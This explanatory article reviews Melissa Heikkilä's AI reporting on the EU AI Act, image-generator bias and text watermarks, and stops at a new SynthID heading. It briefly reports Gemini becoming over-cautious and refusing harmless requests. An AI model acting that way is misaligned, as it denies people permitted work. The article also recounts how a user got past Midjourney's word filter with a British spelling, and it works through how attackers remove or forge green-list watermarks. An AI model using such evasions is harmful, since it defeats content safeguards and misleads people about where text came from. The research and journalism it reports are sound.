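# Melissa Heikkilä's AI reporting at MIT Technology Review, 2022 to 2024

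## Who Melissa Heikkilä is and how she covered the EU AI Act

Melissa Heikkilä is a Finnish journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) as a senior reporter for MIT Technology Review from May 2022 until January 2025. She also wrote The Algorithm, the magazine's weekly AI newsletter. Her best-known work from those years is about the European Union's AI Act, bias in image generators, watermarks for AI-generated content, and the security of chatbots.

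She came to the magazine with a background in policy reporting. According to Talking Biz News, a site that tracks job moves in business journalism, she had worked at the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat, The Economist and Politico Europe, where she was AI correspondent. The site also reported her later move to the Financial Times, where she started on 27 January 2025. Her MIT Technology Review biography adds that she was once a news anchor. Her time at Politico is the most relevant here because she was in Brussels while EU officials were drafting the AI Act, the union's general law on AI, and she kept following it after she left Politico.

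The Algorithm was an email newsletter. An issue opened with an essay by Heikkilä, followed by a longer item that often pointed to a colleague's story, and ended with short notes on news from elsewhere. She liked to add her own verdict to these notes. When Britain's prime minister pitched his country as the world's home for AI regulation in June 2023, she wrote "I'm skeptical", reasoning that British AI companies would have to obey EU law anyway if they wanted European business.

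### A specialist beat becomes general news

Much of what she covered involves two kinds of program, language models and image generators. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, makes pictures from a written description. Both learn from training data, very large collections of text or images gathered mostly from the internet. Faults in this data carry over into what the programs produce.

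OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after Heikkilä joined the magazine, and her subject became mainstream almost overnight. She described the change in *Why the Stories We Tell About AI Matter with Melissa Heikkilä*, an episode of The Good Robot, a podcast about feminism and technology. A year earlier AI had been a "super niche nerdy topic"; now she overheard strangers on ski lifts discussing how ChatGPT wrote copy for their businesses. The attention made her job harder. Everyone was writing about the same thing, many of them for the first time, and a newsroom in a hurry could easily repeat a tech company's version of the story.

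She advised other reporters to find out how a system works before writing about it, and to explain that to readers, flaws included. She also advised them to use plain words, such as saying that a chatbot makes things up instead of saying that it "hallucinates". She was most annoyed by coverage that treats software as if it had a mind, such as stories in which a chatbot tells someone to leave his wife. She said the program is generating text, and a reporter who writes as though it wanted something gives the company "free PR". Her concern was also political, because with no AI regulation in place, she saw press scrutiny as one of the strongest ways to hold the companies to account.

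In the same answer she called these programs "simple stupid systems", a description that has aged badly. But the rule against attributing minds to them doesn't depend on it, because readers learn more from an explanation of why a model produced some output than from a story about its moods, however capable the model is. She hoped AI would "become very boring", as translation and transcription software already had.

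### Present harms and talk of catastrophe

In the spring of 2023, leading figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023) with the editor John Mecklin, they kept it to 22 words because they did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

Heikkilä (2023) took up the subject on 19 June in a newsletter, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. She reported from a rooftop gathering at Meta's Paris office, where the company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun also saw a commercial motive behind the warnings, because OpenAI was ahead and regulation would "slam the door" on those behind it. Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta, argued that a rational comparison of risks multiplies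 the probability of each outcome by the harm it would cause. If someone treats the harm of extinction as infinite, the product is infinite however small the probability, so no other risk can outrank it and people stop discussing other harms.

The arithmetic is right, but it only counts against people who treat the harm as infinite, which the 22-word statement doesn't do. Governments plan for pandemics and nuclear war without dropping everything else. Similarly, LeCun's charge of self-interest may fit OpenAI, but it fits Geoffrey Hinton much less well, since he had left Google by then.

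Heikkilä did not endorse either argument herself, and she told readers that Meta might like them because it had been slow to release its best models and was betting on open ones. Still, her sympathies are fairly clear. In the issue, she named Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most eminent researchers on the worried side, but did not give their reasons. Further down, she pointed readers to an open letter from researchers who wanted attention on current harms. Nine months later, she recommended a New Yorker article on "AI doomsayers" partly because it raised the question of who deserves a hearing on AI's harms. Ten days before her June issue, a colleague with similar sympathies, Ryan-Mosley (2023), had devoted much of another MIT Technology Review newsletter, *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, to critics such as the researcher Timnit Gebru, who called the extinction talk "a diversion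 tactic".

The case for the opposite emphasis starts with the claim that nobody has to choose. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* (2023), a magazine editorial from the same month, listed privacy, inequality and jobs among its worries alongside the end of life on earth, and insisted that the larger worry did not distract from the rest. In 2025 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini observed that doom arguments sound like science fiction, and that many reasonable researchers who reject them go on to dismiss risks that are a few years away or already here, including machine-made decisions on parole and health care. Those are Heikkilä's own concerns, but one could also read Carlini's point as a reason to keep the wilder scenarios out of the conversation, which is roughly what Pineau wanted.

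The line between the two kinds of risk has also shifted. In 2026 the European Parliament invited the AI company Anthropic to a hearing on its Mythos model, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* noted. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because the model was skilled at hacking.

### How the AI Act sorts AI by risk

The AI Act is mostly a law about present harms, and lawmakers added rules for the most powerful models late. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace the Act's structure to European product safety law, in which a manufacturer has to meet set requirements before selling a product. The Act applies that idea to software and makes the requirements depend on the software's purpose. It sets strict requirements for a program that sorts job applicants, because the program can deprive someone of a living,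 but not for one that sorts holiday photos, even if both use the same technique.

The Act bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine, among them social scoring, harmful manipulation, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The list also includes live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions that became the most disputed part of the law.

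High-risk systems are legal but strictly regulated. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as software for robot-assisted surgery, or if its purpose is listed in an annex to the Act, which includes exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring. Developers of these systems must reduce risks, use good data, keep documentation and make sure a human can oversee the result. Lighter transparency rules apply below this class. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and they must label AI-generated content. The Act places no duties on other systems, such as spam filters.

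General-purpose AI models do not fit this scheme, because it assigns risk by use and they have many uses. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added one that regulates these models by their capabilities. Their makers must keep technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against hackers and report serious incidents.

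### From the leaked draft to the December 2023 deal

Heikkilä began covering the Act at Politico. In March 2024 she wrote that she had been "the first reporter to get the scoop" on an early draft in 2021, and the public record supports her. On 14 April 2021, a week before the Commission was due to present its proposal, *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* (Heikkilä, 2021) described a draft "obtained by POLITICO". Verdict, a technology news site, wrote that week that Politico had broken the news. *Leaked Commission's plan on artificial intelligence* (2021), written by a member of the European Parliament and published on kolaja.eu, also credits Politico with publishing the leak. Another reporter could have had the draft earlier without publishing it, but Heikkilä was evidently the first to report on it.

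Her report outlined the main provisions of the later law. Software that scans CVs, rates creditworthiness or helps decide on benefits and asylum claims would count as high-risk and face extra scrutiny, and fines could reach €20 million or 4 percent of turnover. One sentence loosely described the Commission as banning certain uses of "high-risk" systems altogether. The Act treats banned uses and high-risk systems as separate classes, and her reporting blurred them again in 2024.

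In her first month at MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä (2022) published *A quick guide to the most important AI law*. The guide introduced the Act through the harms it was meant to prevent, such as wrongful arrests, wrong grades for students and financial ruin, which often hit women and minorities hardest. She called the Act "the mother of all AI laws" and thought it could set a global standard if it worked.

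By June 2023 the Parliament had agreed its own version, and Heikkilä listed its demands in her newsletter: a total ban on live biometric identification and predictive policing in public places, transparency duties for large models, and high-risk status for recommendation algorithms. She warned that the final text would be a compromise, expected it by December, and singled out facial recognition as the dispute to watch, since member states wanted to keep it for policing. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, much as she had forecast, and the Associated Press, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023), named generative AI and police use of face recognition among the most controversial points.

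Comparing her account of the deal with the June issue also shows that the Parliament gave up classing recommender systems as high-risk. MIT Technology Review's *Five things you need to know about the EU’s new AI Act* puts them among the vast majority of uses that "will get a free pass".

### The argument over the law

In December 2023, Heikkilä argued that the Act would bind AI companies in a way their own promises can't. Companies like to talk about ethics, but they can change their ethics policies whenever they please, and the teams responsible for them are often among the first to be laid off. Her example was OpenAI, which began as an open research lab and then closed off its research to protect its lead. The Act also reaches beyond the tech industry, since banks and insurers would have to assess how their use of AI affects people's fundamental rights. In March 2024 she added that citizens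 would have the right to complain about an AI system and get an explanation of its decisions, but she cautioned that few people know enough about algorithms to notice when one has harmed them.

Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act* that both tech lobbyists and digital rights groups immediately criticized the deal.

Rights groups saw facial recognition as the Act's great failure. The European Digital Rights network (EDRi) said in its statement *EU AI Act* (2023) that it was "too soon to celebrate". Amnesty adviser Mher Hakobyan, quoted by Common Dreams, argued that no safeguard can prevent the harm this technology does, so only a complete ban would help. Heikkilä acknowledged this objection in her March 2024 newsletter. She wrote of "pretty huge caveats", explained that police could still use facial recognition in public to fight serious crimes such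 as terrorism or kidnapping, and quoted Access Now, which had called the Act a "failure for human rights".

Later events lend the critics some support. A 2025 article in Tech Policy Press cited Austria, which had used facial recognition to track climate activists, and Hungary, which had legalised its use at Pride marches. Neither case looks much like terrorism or kidnapping, so the exceptions Heikkilä described do not obviously cover them. According to the article, part of the problem was another gap, which lets member states invoke national security. That exemption was deliberate. The Brussels reporter Luca Bertuzzi told Tech Policy Press in December 2023 that it was becoming a recurring theme in EU laws, with countries like France behind it.

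Another objection from this side, which Heikkilä's March newsletter did not mention, is that the Act lets developers judge for themselves whether their systems count as high-risk. AlgorithmWatch's *AI act* guide blames industry lobbying for this and warns that developers can use it to escape most of the requirements. If that is right, the "strict rules" for high-risk systems bind mainly the companies that classify their own systems as high-risk.

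Industry complained about cost and vagueness. The Week's *The EU's landmark AI Act 'rushed' out as countdown begins on compliance* quoted Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the trade body DigitalEurope, who predicted that Europeans would be "hiring lawyers" while everybody else hired coders. Heikkilä in effect replied that most AI uses fall outside the Act's duties. That is true, but it is little comfort to Andreas Cleve, the other executive in the article, whose start-up is in healthcare, one of the sectors where the duties apply.

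Another criticism was that the Act was too lenient on the largest models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, thought it might become a "paper tiger", with too little enforcement capacity and glaring loopholes in the rules for those models. Heikkilä had made a milder version of this point in December, writing in a heading that AI companies "still have a lot of wiggle room".

### The March 2024 newsletter against the law

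On 13 March 2024 the Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46. Five days later Heikkilä published *The AI Act is done. Here’s what will (and won’t) change* (2024), which is probably her most useful piece on the law and also the one with the most errors.

The first is small. She called the vote the "final bureaucratic hoop", but the member states still had to approve the text, as Meyer (2024) noted, which left room for delay. She expected the law to enter into force in May and the bans to apply by the end of the year. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024 and the bans took effect on 2 February 2025, so the interval was about six months, as her forecast implied, but it began later than she expected.

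The more serious error concerns what the Act forbids. Under a heading about bans, she wrote that the Act restricts uses posing a high risk to fundamental rights, "such as in healthcare, education, and policing", and then that these "will be outlawed by the end of the year". The Act did not outlaw them. A hospital may use a high-risk system, and a school may score exams with one, if the developer and the user meet their duties. Heikkilä knew this, because further down in the same issue she explained that developers in high-risk sectors would have new obligations, and her 2022 guide and her article on the December deal both had it right. So this looks like a slip in a summary written to a weekly deadline. But a subscriber who read only the first item would have come away thinking that the EU was about to outlaw AI in medicine.

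The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the actual timetable. The Parliament's research service last updated this overview in October 2026, and it includes the changes the EU made this year.

| Part of the Act | Heikkilä, March 2024 | Act as passed in 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | May 2024 | 1 August 2024 | no change |
| Bans | end of 2024 | 2 February 2025 | no change; one added from 2 December 2026 |
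| General-purpose AI models | no date | 2 August 2025 | no change |
| High-risk uses listed in the annex | "in three years" | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | "in three years" | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Her "three years" was a year too long for the listed high-risk uses when she wrote it, but the postponement has since brought the law's timeline closer to her figure.

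The amendment is Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* puts the Council's final vote on 29 June 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reproduces the regulation's full title, which is dated 8 July. The Parliament's overview dates the adoption to 29 May, probably by mistake. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started.

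Missing standards were a large part of the reason. The Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that translate its broad requirements into things an engineer can check. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for a set covering high-risk systems, due in April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation.

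The Parliament adopted a position supporting a delay by 569 votes to 45, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Talks with the member states then broke down for a time over the requirements for machinery and medical devices. The final text also made the law stricter in one respect by banning systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

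Heikkilä had written in March 2024 that "the hard work starts now", and that regulators would first have to get set up. This proved more accurate than her dates, since slow progress in setting up national oversight was among the problems the amendment was meant to fix. She did not foresee that the EU would move the deadlines. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers even that a missed chance, arguing that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only gave Brussels more time, leaving those requirements largely unchanged. The first of those requirements will apply in December 2027, more than six years after Politico published the draft.

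## Bias in image generators

An image generator is biased when it depicts groups of people in systematically different ways. The bias can come from the training data, from the part of the model that links words to pictures, or from the decisions of the company that builds a product on the model. Heikkilä wrote about all three, and her reporting included testing an app on herself.

### The Lensa test

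Lensa, a photo-editing app by Prisma Labs, went viral in late 2022 with Magic Avatars, a feature that turns selfies into stylised portraits. According to *Avatars Gone Wild*, an article on deeplearning.ai, users uploaded 10 to 20 photos, chose a gender and paid $3.99 for 50 pictures, on top of a subscription. The terms of service barred nudes.

Heikkilä hoped for avatars showing her as an astronaut or warrior, like those some of her colleagues had received. Of her 100 avatars, 16 were topless, and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes or sexualised poses. She has Asian heritage, and many of the pictures showed generic Asian women who looked like anime or video-game characters. A white female colleague got only a couple of nudes, while a colleague with Chinese heritage got results similar to Heikkilä's.

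Heikkilä then told the app that she was male. The portraits became more realistic, with clothes and neutral poses, and in several she wore the white coat of a chef or a doctor. But by her account the app still produced some female nudes. The newsletter version of the story in MIT Technology Review leaves those out, which makes the difference between the two settings seem greater than it was.

One user's test can show that an app does something its own terms forbid, and 30 pictures out of 100 is too many to be a fluke, but the test doesn't measure how often this happens to Asian women or how much less often it happens to white women. Heikkilä gave no exact counts for her colleagues, and people who get ordinary avatars rarely write articles about them. Popular Science's *The good and the bad of Lensa’s AI portraits* mentions one similar case, the writer Mia Mercado, who is half Filipina and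 mostly got pictures of an "ambiguously Asian woman" with a large chest.

Heikkilä's result with the male setting is the most informative, because she changed only the setting and kept her face the same. The setting evidently made a difference, but she could not tell whether Prisma had written more revealing prompts for women or whether the word "woman" was enough to produce the nudes.

### Data, CLIP and company choices

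Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, an open model from Stability AI. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a huge open collection of captioned images from the internet. Heikkilä's main explanation was that the internet is full of pictures of barely dressed women, so the data set is too, and the model learns to sexualise women.

Her evidence included *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), an audit of a smaller data set, LAION-400M. The researchers typed harmless words such as "Asian", "Nigerian" and "aunty" into its search page and got pornography. The search software might have caused some of these results, so they also counted entries containing sexual terms. Of the 37,769 entries with "Latina" in the caption, 28 percent had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. The same was true of 34 percent of the 34,516 entries with "desi", a word for South Asians.

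These percentages are rough. The search terms included "hot", which would also match "photo" if the search accepted parts of words, and the search would miss pornography with an innocent caption. But the researchers saw for themselves that the data contained plenty of pornography. Heikkilä had reported in September 2022 that a search for "Asian" in Stable Diffusion's training data returned almost nothing but porn. That result also calls for caution, since a search page shows the best matches rather than a random sample.

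CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) links words to pictures. It turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. OpenAI trained the original version on 400 million captioned images. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and CLIP's numbers for the prompt guide each step. If those numbers tie "woman" to sexual content, the picture will become more sexual, whatever the user wanted. Aylin Caliskan, a University of Washington researcher who had studied CLIP, told Heikkilä that it associated women with sexual content and men with careers in fields such as medicine and science.

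Other research supports Caliskan. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) cites a study that found sexual objectification in nine CLIP models. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral, feminine and masculine versions of the same prompts in three versions of Stable Diffusion, and traced the gender differences to the numerical representation of the prompt, which is computed before the image is generated. But CLIP was also trained on data from the web, and the makers of LAION-400M used it to filter their dataset, discarding every image whose similarity to its caption, as measured by CLIP, was below 0.3. It is therefore hard to separate CLIP from the training data as a cause of bias.

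Ryan Steed, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, placed more of the responsibility on the companies. "Someone has to choose the training data," he told Heikkilä, and someone decides whether to do anything about the biases. Prisma Labs replied that "sporadic sexualization" happens to people of all genders, though in different ways. It also argued that neither it nor Stability AI could have consciously built in a bias, because the model had learned from unfiltered online data.

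One weakness in Prisma's defence is that Stability AI had released the original model with a safety filter that would have removed such pictures. A Stability AI spokesperson said Lensa did not appear to use the filter. Prisma later adjusted how the app connected certain words and images, so it evidently could intervene. Heikkilä went further in her newsletter, writing that "somebody made the conscious decision" to highlight certain body parts. Her test doesn't show that, because a company that skipped the filter and left the rest to the model would have produced much the same pictures.

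### "Stable Bias" and the 97 percent

In March 2023 Heikkilä reported on a much larger test by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and Leipzig University, who had cited her Lensa article as an example of the anecdotal evidence that showed a need for more systematic work. For *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) generated about 96,500 images with DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Most prompts named one of 150 occupations, as in "Photo portrait of a CEO", with or without one of 20 adjectives such as "ambitious".

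People in generated pictures have no gender or ethnicity of their own, and the researchers did not want to assign them any by eye, so they used two indirect measures. For the simpler one, they had software caption each image and counted the gendered words in the captions. Words for women made up 20 percent of the total for DALL-E 2 and 38 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while women made up 47 percent of workers in American labour statistics.

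The other measure took more steps. The researchers generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, such as "Latinx woman", and had software sort them into clusters of similar images. They then assigned every occupation picture to its closest cluster and calculated how evenly the pictures spread out, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pictures in cluster $i$. With 12 clusters, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 2.30, equivalent to an even spread over about five clusters. DALL-E 2 scored 1.36, equivalent to an even spread over between two and three.

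Heikkilä's article, as quoted in href.leiden.digital's *See how biased AI image models are*, stated that DALL-E 2 "generated white men 97% of the time" for prompts like "CEO" or "director". In the preprint, the figure is the share of those pictures, over 97 percent, that fell into a cluster the researchers describe as mostly "white" and "man". None of the pictures that defined this cluster came from a prompt with the word "woman", so "men" is a fair reading. "White" is looser, because only 57 percent of the defining pictures came from prompts with "White" or "Caucasian", and 29 percent came from prompts that named no ethnicity. The same cluster held 74 percent of DALL-E 2's pictures across all occupations, so the heavy skew was not limited to prompts like "CEO".

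Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues presented the final version at the NeurIPS conference. Its main text no longer includes the CEO figure. The 97.66 percent that does appear there is the share of captions with a gendered word. The paper's most useful result is a comparison with the real workforce. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by their share of women and measured how many pictures fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

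| Occupations, by share of women | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 roughly matched the labour market in occupations dominated by one sex, but overrepresented men in mixed ones. DALL-E 2 overrepresented men in both. These results support Heikkilä's claim that the models amplify stereotypes as well as reflecting them, but they support her explanation less firmly. She attributed the bias to training on images from the internet, whereas Luccioni and her colleagues thought it hard to tell which component was responsible.

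One likely cause is the filtering of sexual content from training data. OpenAI filtered explicit images out of DALL-E 2's training data and found that pictures of women became rarer. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) reports the company's hypothesis that the filter removed more images of women because they were more likely to look sexualised. Stable Diffusion 2, whose makers also filtered for sexual content, was less diverse than version 1.4. Three systems are too few to prove a rule, but filtering, the obvious remedy for the sexualised images Lensa made of Heikkilä, may have removed women from pictures of doctors and directors.

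### Banning words

Blocking prompts takes less work than cleaning data. In February 2023 Heikkilä reported that the image generator Midjourney had banned words about the human reproductive system. Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, had tried to make a fun picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ, and Midjourney blocked the prompt. It also blocked "cervix", "uterine" and "sperm", but allowed "liver" and "kidney".

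PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), summarizing her story, reports that the ban was meant to be temporary and to keep users from making shocking or gory images. Two months later, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told The Intercept that he was testing algorithms that would be "much smarter" and would not rely on banned words, and added that "nothing is perfect."

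The ban is understandable as a stopgap, but it blocked a harmless gift and failed to stop Rockwell, who got around it by changing "gynecological exam" to the British spelling, "gynaecological". The images that resulted showed nudity and injuries that had nothing to do with medicine. Bill Howe, a researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies "lock down the prompts" because it is the cheapest and quickest option, and that this produces masses of false positives and false negatives. He would rather fix the data, for example by including equal numbers of sexualised men and women. That is slow and expensive, but unlike banning a word, it would change what the model has learned.

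Heikkilä was sceptical of such fixes in general. OpenAI and Stability AI said they had reduced bias by measures such as blocking certain prompts, but Heikkilä (2023) wrote in *See how biased AI image models are for yourself* that Hugging Face's new tools showed how limited these fixes were.

### Correcting too much

A company can also push the generator towards diversity. OpenAI announced a technique for doing this in DALL-E 2 in July 2022, and many observers suspected that it worked by quietly adding words to users' prompts. Google built its own correction into its Gemini chatbot, but the correction went wrong in February 2024. *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis* (Gilliard, 2024) described pictures of German soldiers in Wehrmacht uniform, none of them white. When pressed further, Gemini seemed to resist drawing white people at all. Morris (2024) reported in *Google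 halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that, three weeks after launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return a single ethnicity, but had not accounted for prompts where a range is clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning consisted of hidden instructions or further training.

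The aim was reasonable and close to what critics of biased generators had asked for. Showing a variety of people makes sense when a prompt leaves ethnicity open, but it is an error when the prompt names an ethnicity or the historical setting determines it. A blanket correction doesn't distinguish between these cases. The opposite failure also occurs. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites earlier research in which even prompts that explicitly asked for people who defied the stereotype had limited effect.

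### Newer generators

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the problem has outlasted the models Heikkilä wrote about. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested DALL-E 3, Meta's Emu, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade with 50 pictures for each of 30 professions. All four often showed unequal numbers of men and women, and none was clearly better than the others.

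*BiasIG* (2026) looks more encouraging on gender. All of the eight models it covers except the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced between the sexes, although they did badly on racial diversity. Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade appear in both studies. Both results could be right, because a model that draws only male mechanics and only female nurses can look balanced overall.

The findings on race agree more. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found no model with substantially diverse output, and the share of people who looked white rose slightly from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to version 3. On average, 56 percent of the people shown in male-dominated occupations looked white, as did 62 percent in female-dominated ones. Whether these shares are too high depends on the benchmark, and the study leaves a full comparison with American labour statistics to later work.

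All of this research depends on how bias is measured. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) found systematic bias in five generators, including Midjourney 6.1 and DALL-E 3, but the standard metrics only partly matched human users' ratings of the same pictures. Caliskan warned Heikkilä in 2022 that biased pictures would flood the internet and become training data for later models. The slight rise in white faces fits that prediction, but a change in filtering or data selection could explain it equally well.

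### Undressing tools

Heikkilä's Lensa article also warned that nothing stopped people from deliberately misusing the technology to make nude images of women from their social media photos, or naked images of children. Such tools are now easy to find. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a service that requires only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and provides the first few pictures for free.

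The EU responded this year by adding a ban to the AI Act, and the European Parliament approved the ban in June. Besides child sexual abuse material, it covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

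The ban also affects general image generators. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers may sell these systems in the EU only if they include adequate safeguards against such material, such as abuse detection. That puts the duty on the company, where Steed had placed much of the blame. Köver asks who will enforce the ban and how likely they are to succeed.

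The ban might not have helped Heikkilä herself, because it protects identifiable people in realistic pictures. She complained about Lensa partly because the women in her avatars looked like cartoons and did not look like her.

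## Watermarks for AI-generated text and images

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into AI output as the model produces it, so that software can later recognise the output as machine-made. The pattern is in the choice of words in text and in the pixels in images. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) explains that Google's video watermark marks every frame. Heikkilä followed text watermarks for almost two years, from a university experiment to their use in Google's Gemini chatbot.

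Watermarks are easy to confuse with provenance metadata and with AI text detectors. Provenance metadata is a signed note attached to a file that records where the file came from and how people edited it. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing programs use. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), image files from the company's chatbot Claude carry such a note, which any C2PA tool can read. The note leaves the picture itself unchanged, so a screenshot doesn't include it. Text copied from a chat window has no file to carry a note.

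AI text detectors look for signs of machine authorship in a text's style. They work without help from the model's developer, but their results are only guesses. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that, by its own figures, caught 26 percent of AI-written text. A news article about watermarking, *How ChatGPT Could Embed a 'Watermark' in the Text It Generates*, puts the share at about half. Both rates are poor, and OpenAI withdrew the tool within the year, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). The paper also cites evidence that such detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers more often, because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. A watermark detector checks for a specific signal instead of style, so its designers can calculate how often it will wrongly flag unmarked text.

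### The green-list method

In January 2023 Heikkilä reported on a watermark from the University of Maryland in *A Watermark for Chatbots Can Expose Text Written By AI*. She wrote that in studies such watermarks had identified AI text "with near certainty". Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out the method, which repeats the same steps for every token, meaning a word or word fragment:

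1. The model reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A higher score makes a token more likely to come next.
2. A program converts the preceding token into a number and feeds that number to a random number generator as its seed. The same token always produces the same seed.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
4. The program adds a fixed bonus to the score of each green token, and the model then picks the next token in the usual way.

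Tom Goldstein, one of the researchers, gave Heikkilä an example. After "beautiful", the word "flower" might be green and "orchid" red, so the model would be more likely to write "flower" than "orchid".

A stricter version of the method bans red tokens, which makes the watermark stronger but can stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". If the other tokens get a bonus instead, the model still writes "Obama", because a bonus of ordinary size affects the choice only where several words would fit, not where one is almost certain.

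To check a text, a detector repeats steps 2 and 3 for each token and counts how many are green. It doesn't need the model, only the rule for making the lists. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will hit green tokens about as often as chance predicts, and the detector measures how far the text departs from that:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $G$ is the number of green ones, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. So $z$ is how many standard deviations the green count is above the expected number.

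The paper's example has 36 tokens and a green list with a quarter of the vocabulary. Unwatermarked text of that length would have 9 green tokens on average, but the example has 28. The surplus is 19 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{36 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 2.6$, so $z$ is about 7.3. The paper's first version gives 7.4, but the probability of such a score by chance is below one in a trillion in both cases.

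The researchers proposed classifying a text as watermarked when $z$ is above 4, which happens by chance in unwatermarked text about three times in 100,000. At that threshold, they detected 98.4 percent of some 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens each. In most of the passages they missed, the model had repeated memorised text, which left few likely options for the next word. Heikkilä's "near certainty" is therefore fair, but only for unedited text from the models they tested.

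### How much editing removes the mark

Heikkilä's January article also included a researcher's estimate that someone would have to change about half the words to remove the watermark. The paper gives a lower figure, roughly a quarter of the tokens. Both figures can be right because they apply to attackers with different knowledge.

If a text has 1,000 tokens, all of them green, and the green list covers half the vocabulary, an attacker who doesn't know the lists has to change about 500 tokens to bring the green count down to what chance predicts. Each new token has a 50 percent chance of being red. The change also reshuffles the lists for the next token, which then has a 50 percent chance of being red too, so each change produces one red token on average. An attacker who knows the lists can produce two red tokens with each change and needs to change only about 250. The reassuring estimate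 that Heikkilä reported therefore depended on the lists staying secret.

In March 2024 she reported in *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* that this secrecy was weaker than it looked. A team at ETH Zürich had attacked five green-list watermarks. The team succeeded about 80 percent of the time in forging the mark, so that other text passed as watermarked, and about 85 percent of the time in removing it.

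She wrote in her first sentence that such attacks render watermarks "useless", which goes further than her own source did. Nikola Jovanović, a member of the team, told her that watermarks were still the most promising way to detect AI content, and added, "If it's better than nothing, it is still useful." In 14 months her account had gone from near certainty to uselessness, while the researchers both times described a tool that works on unaltered text and gets weaker as people tamper with it.

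### SynthID and the Gemini trial

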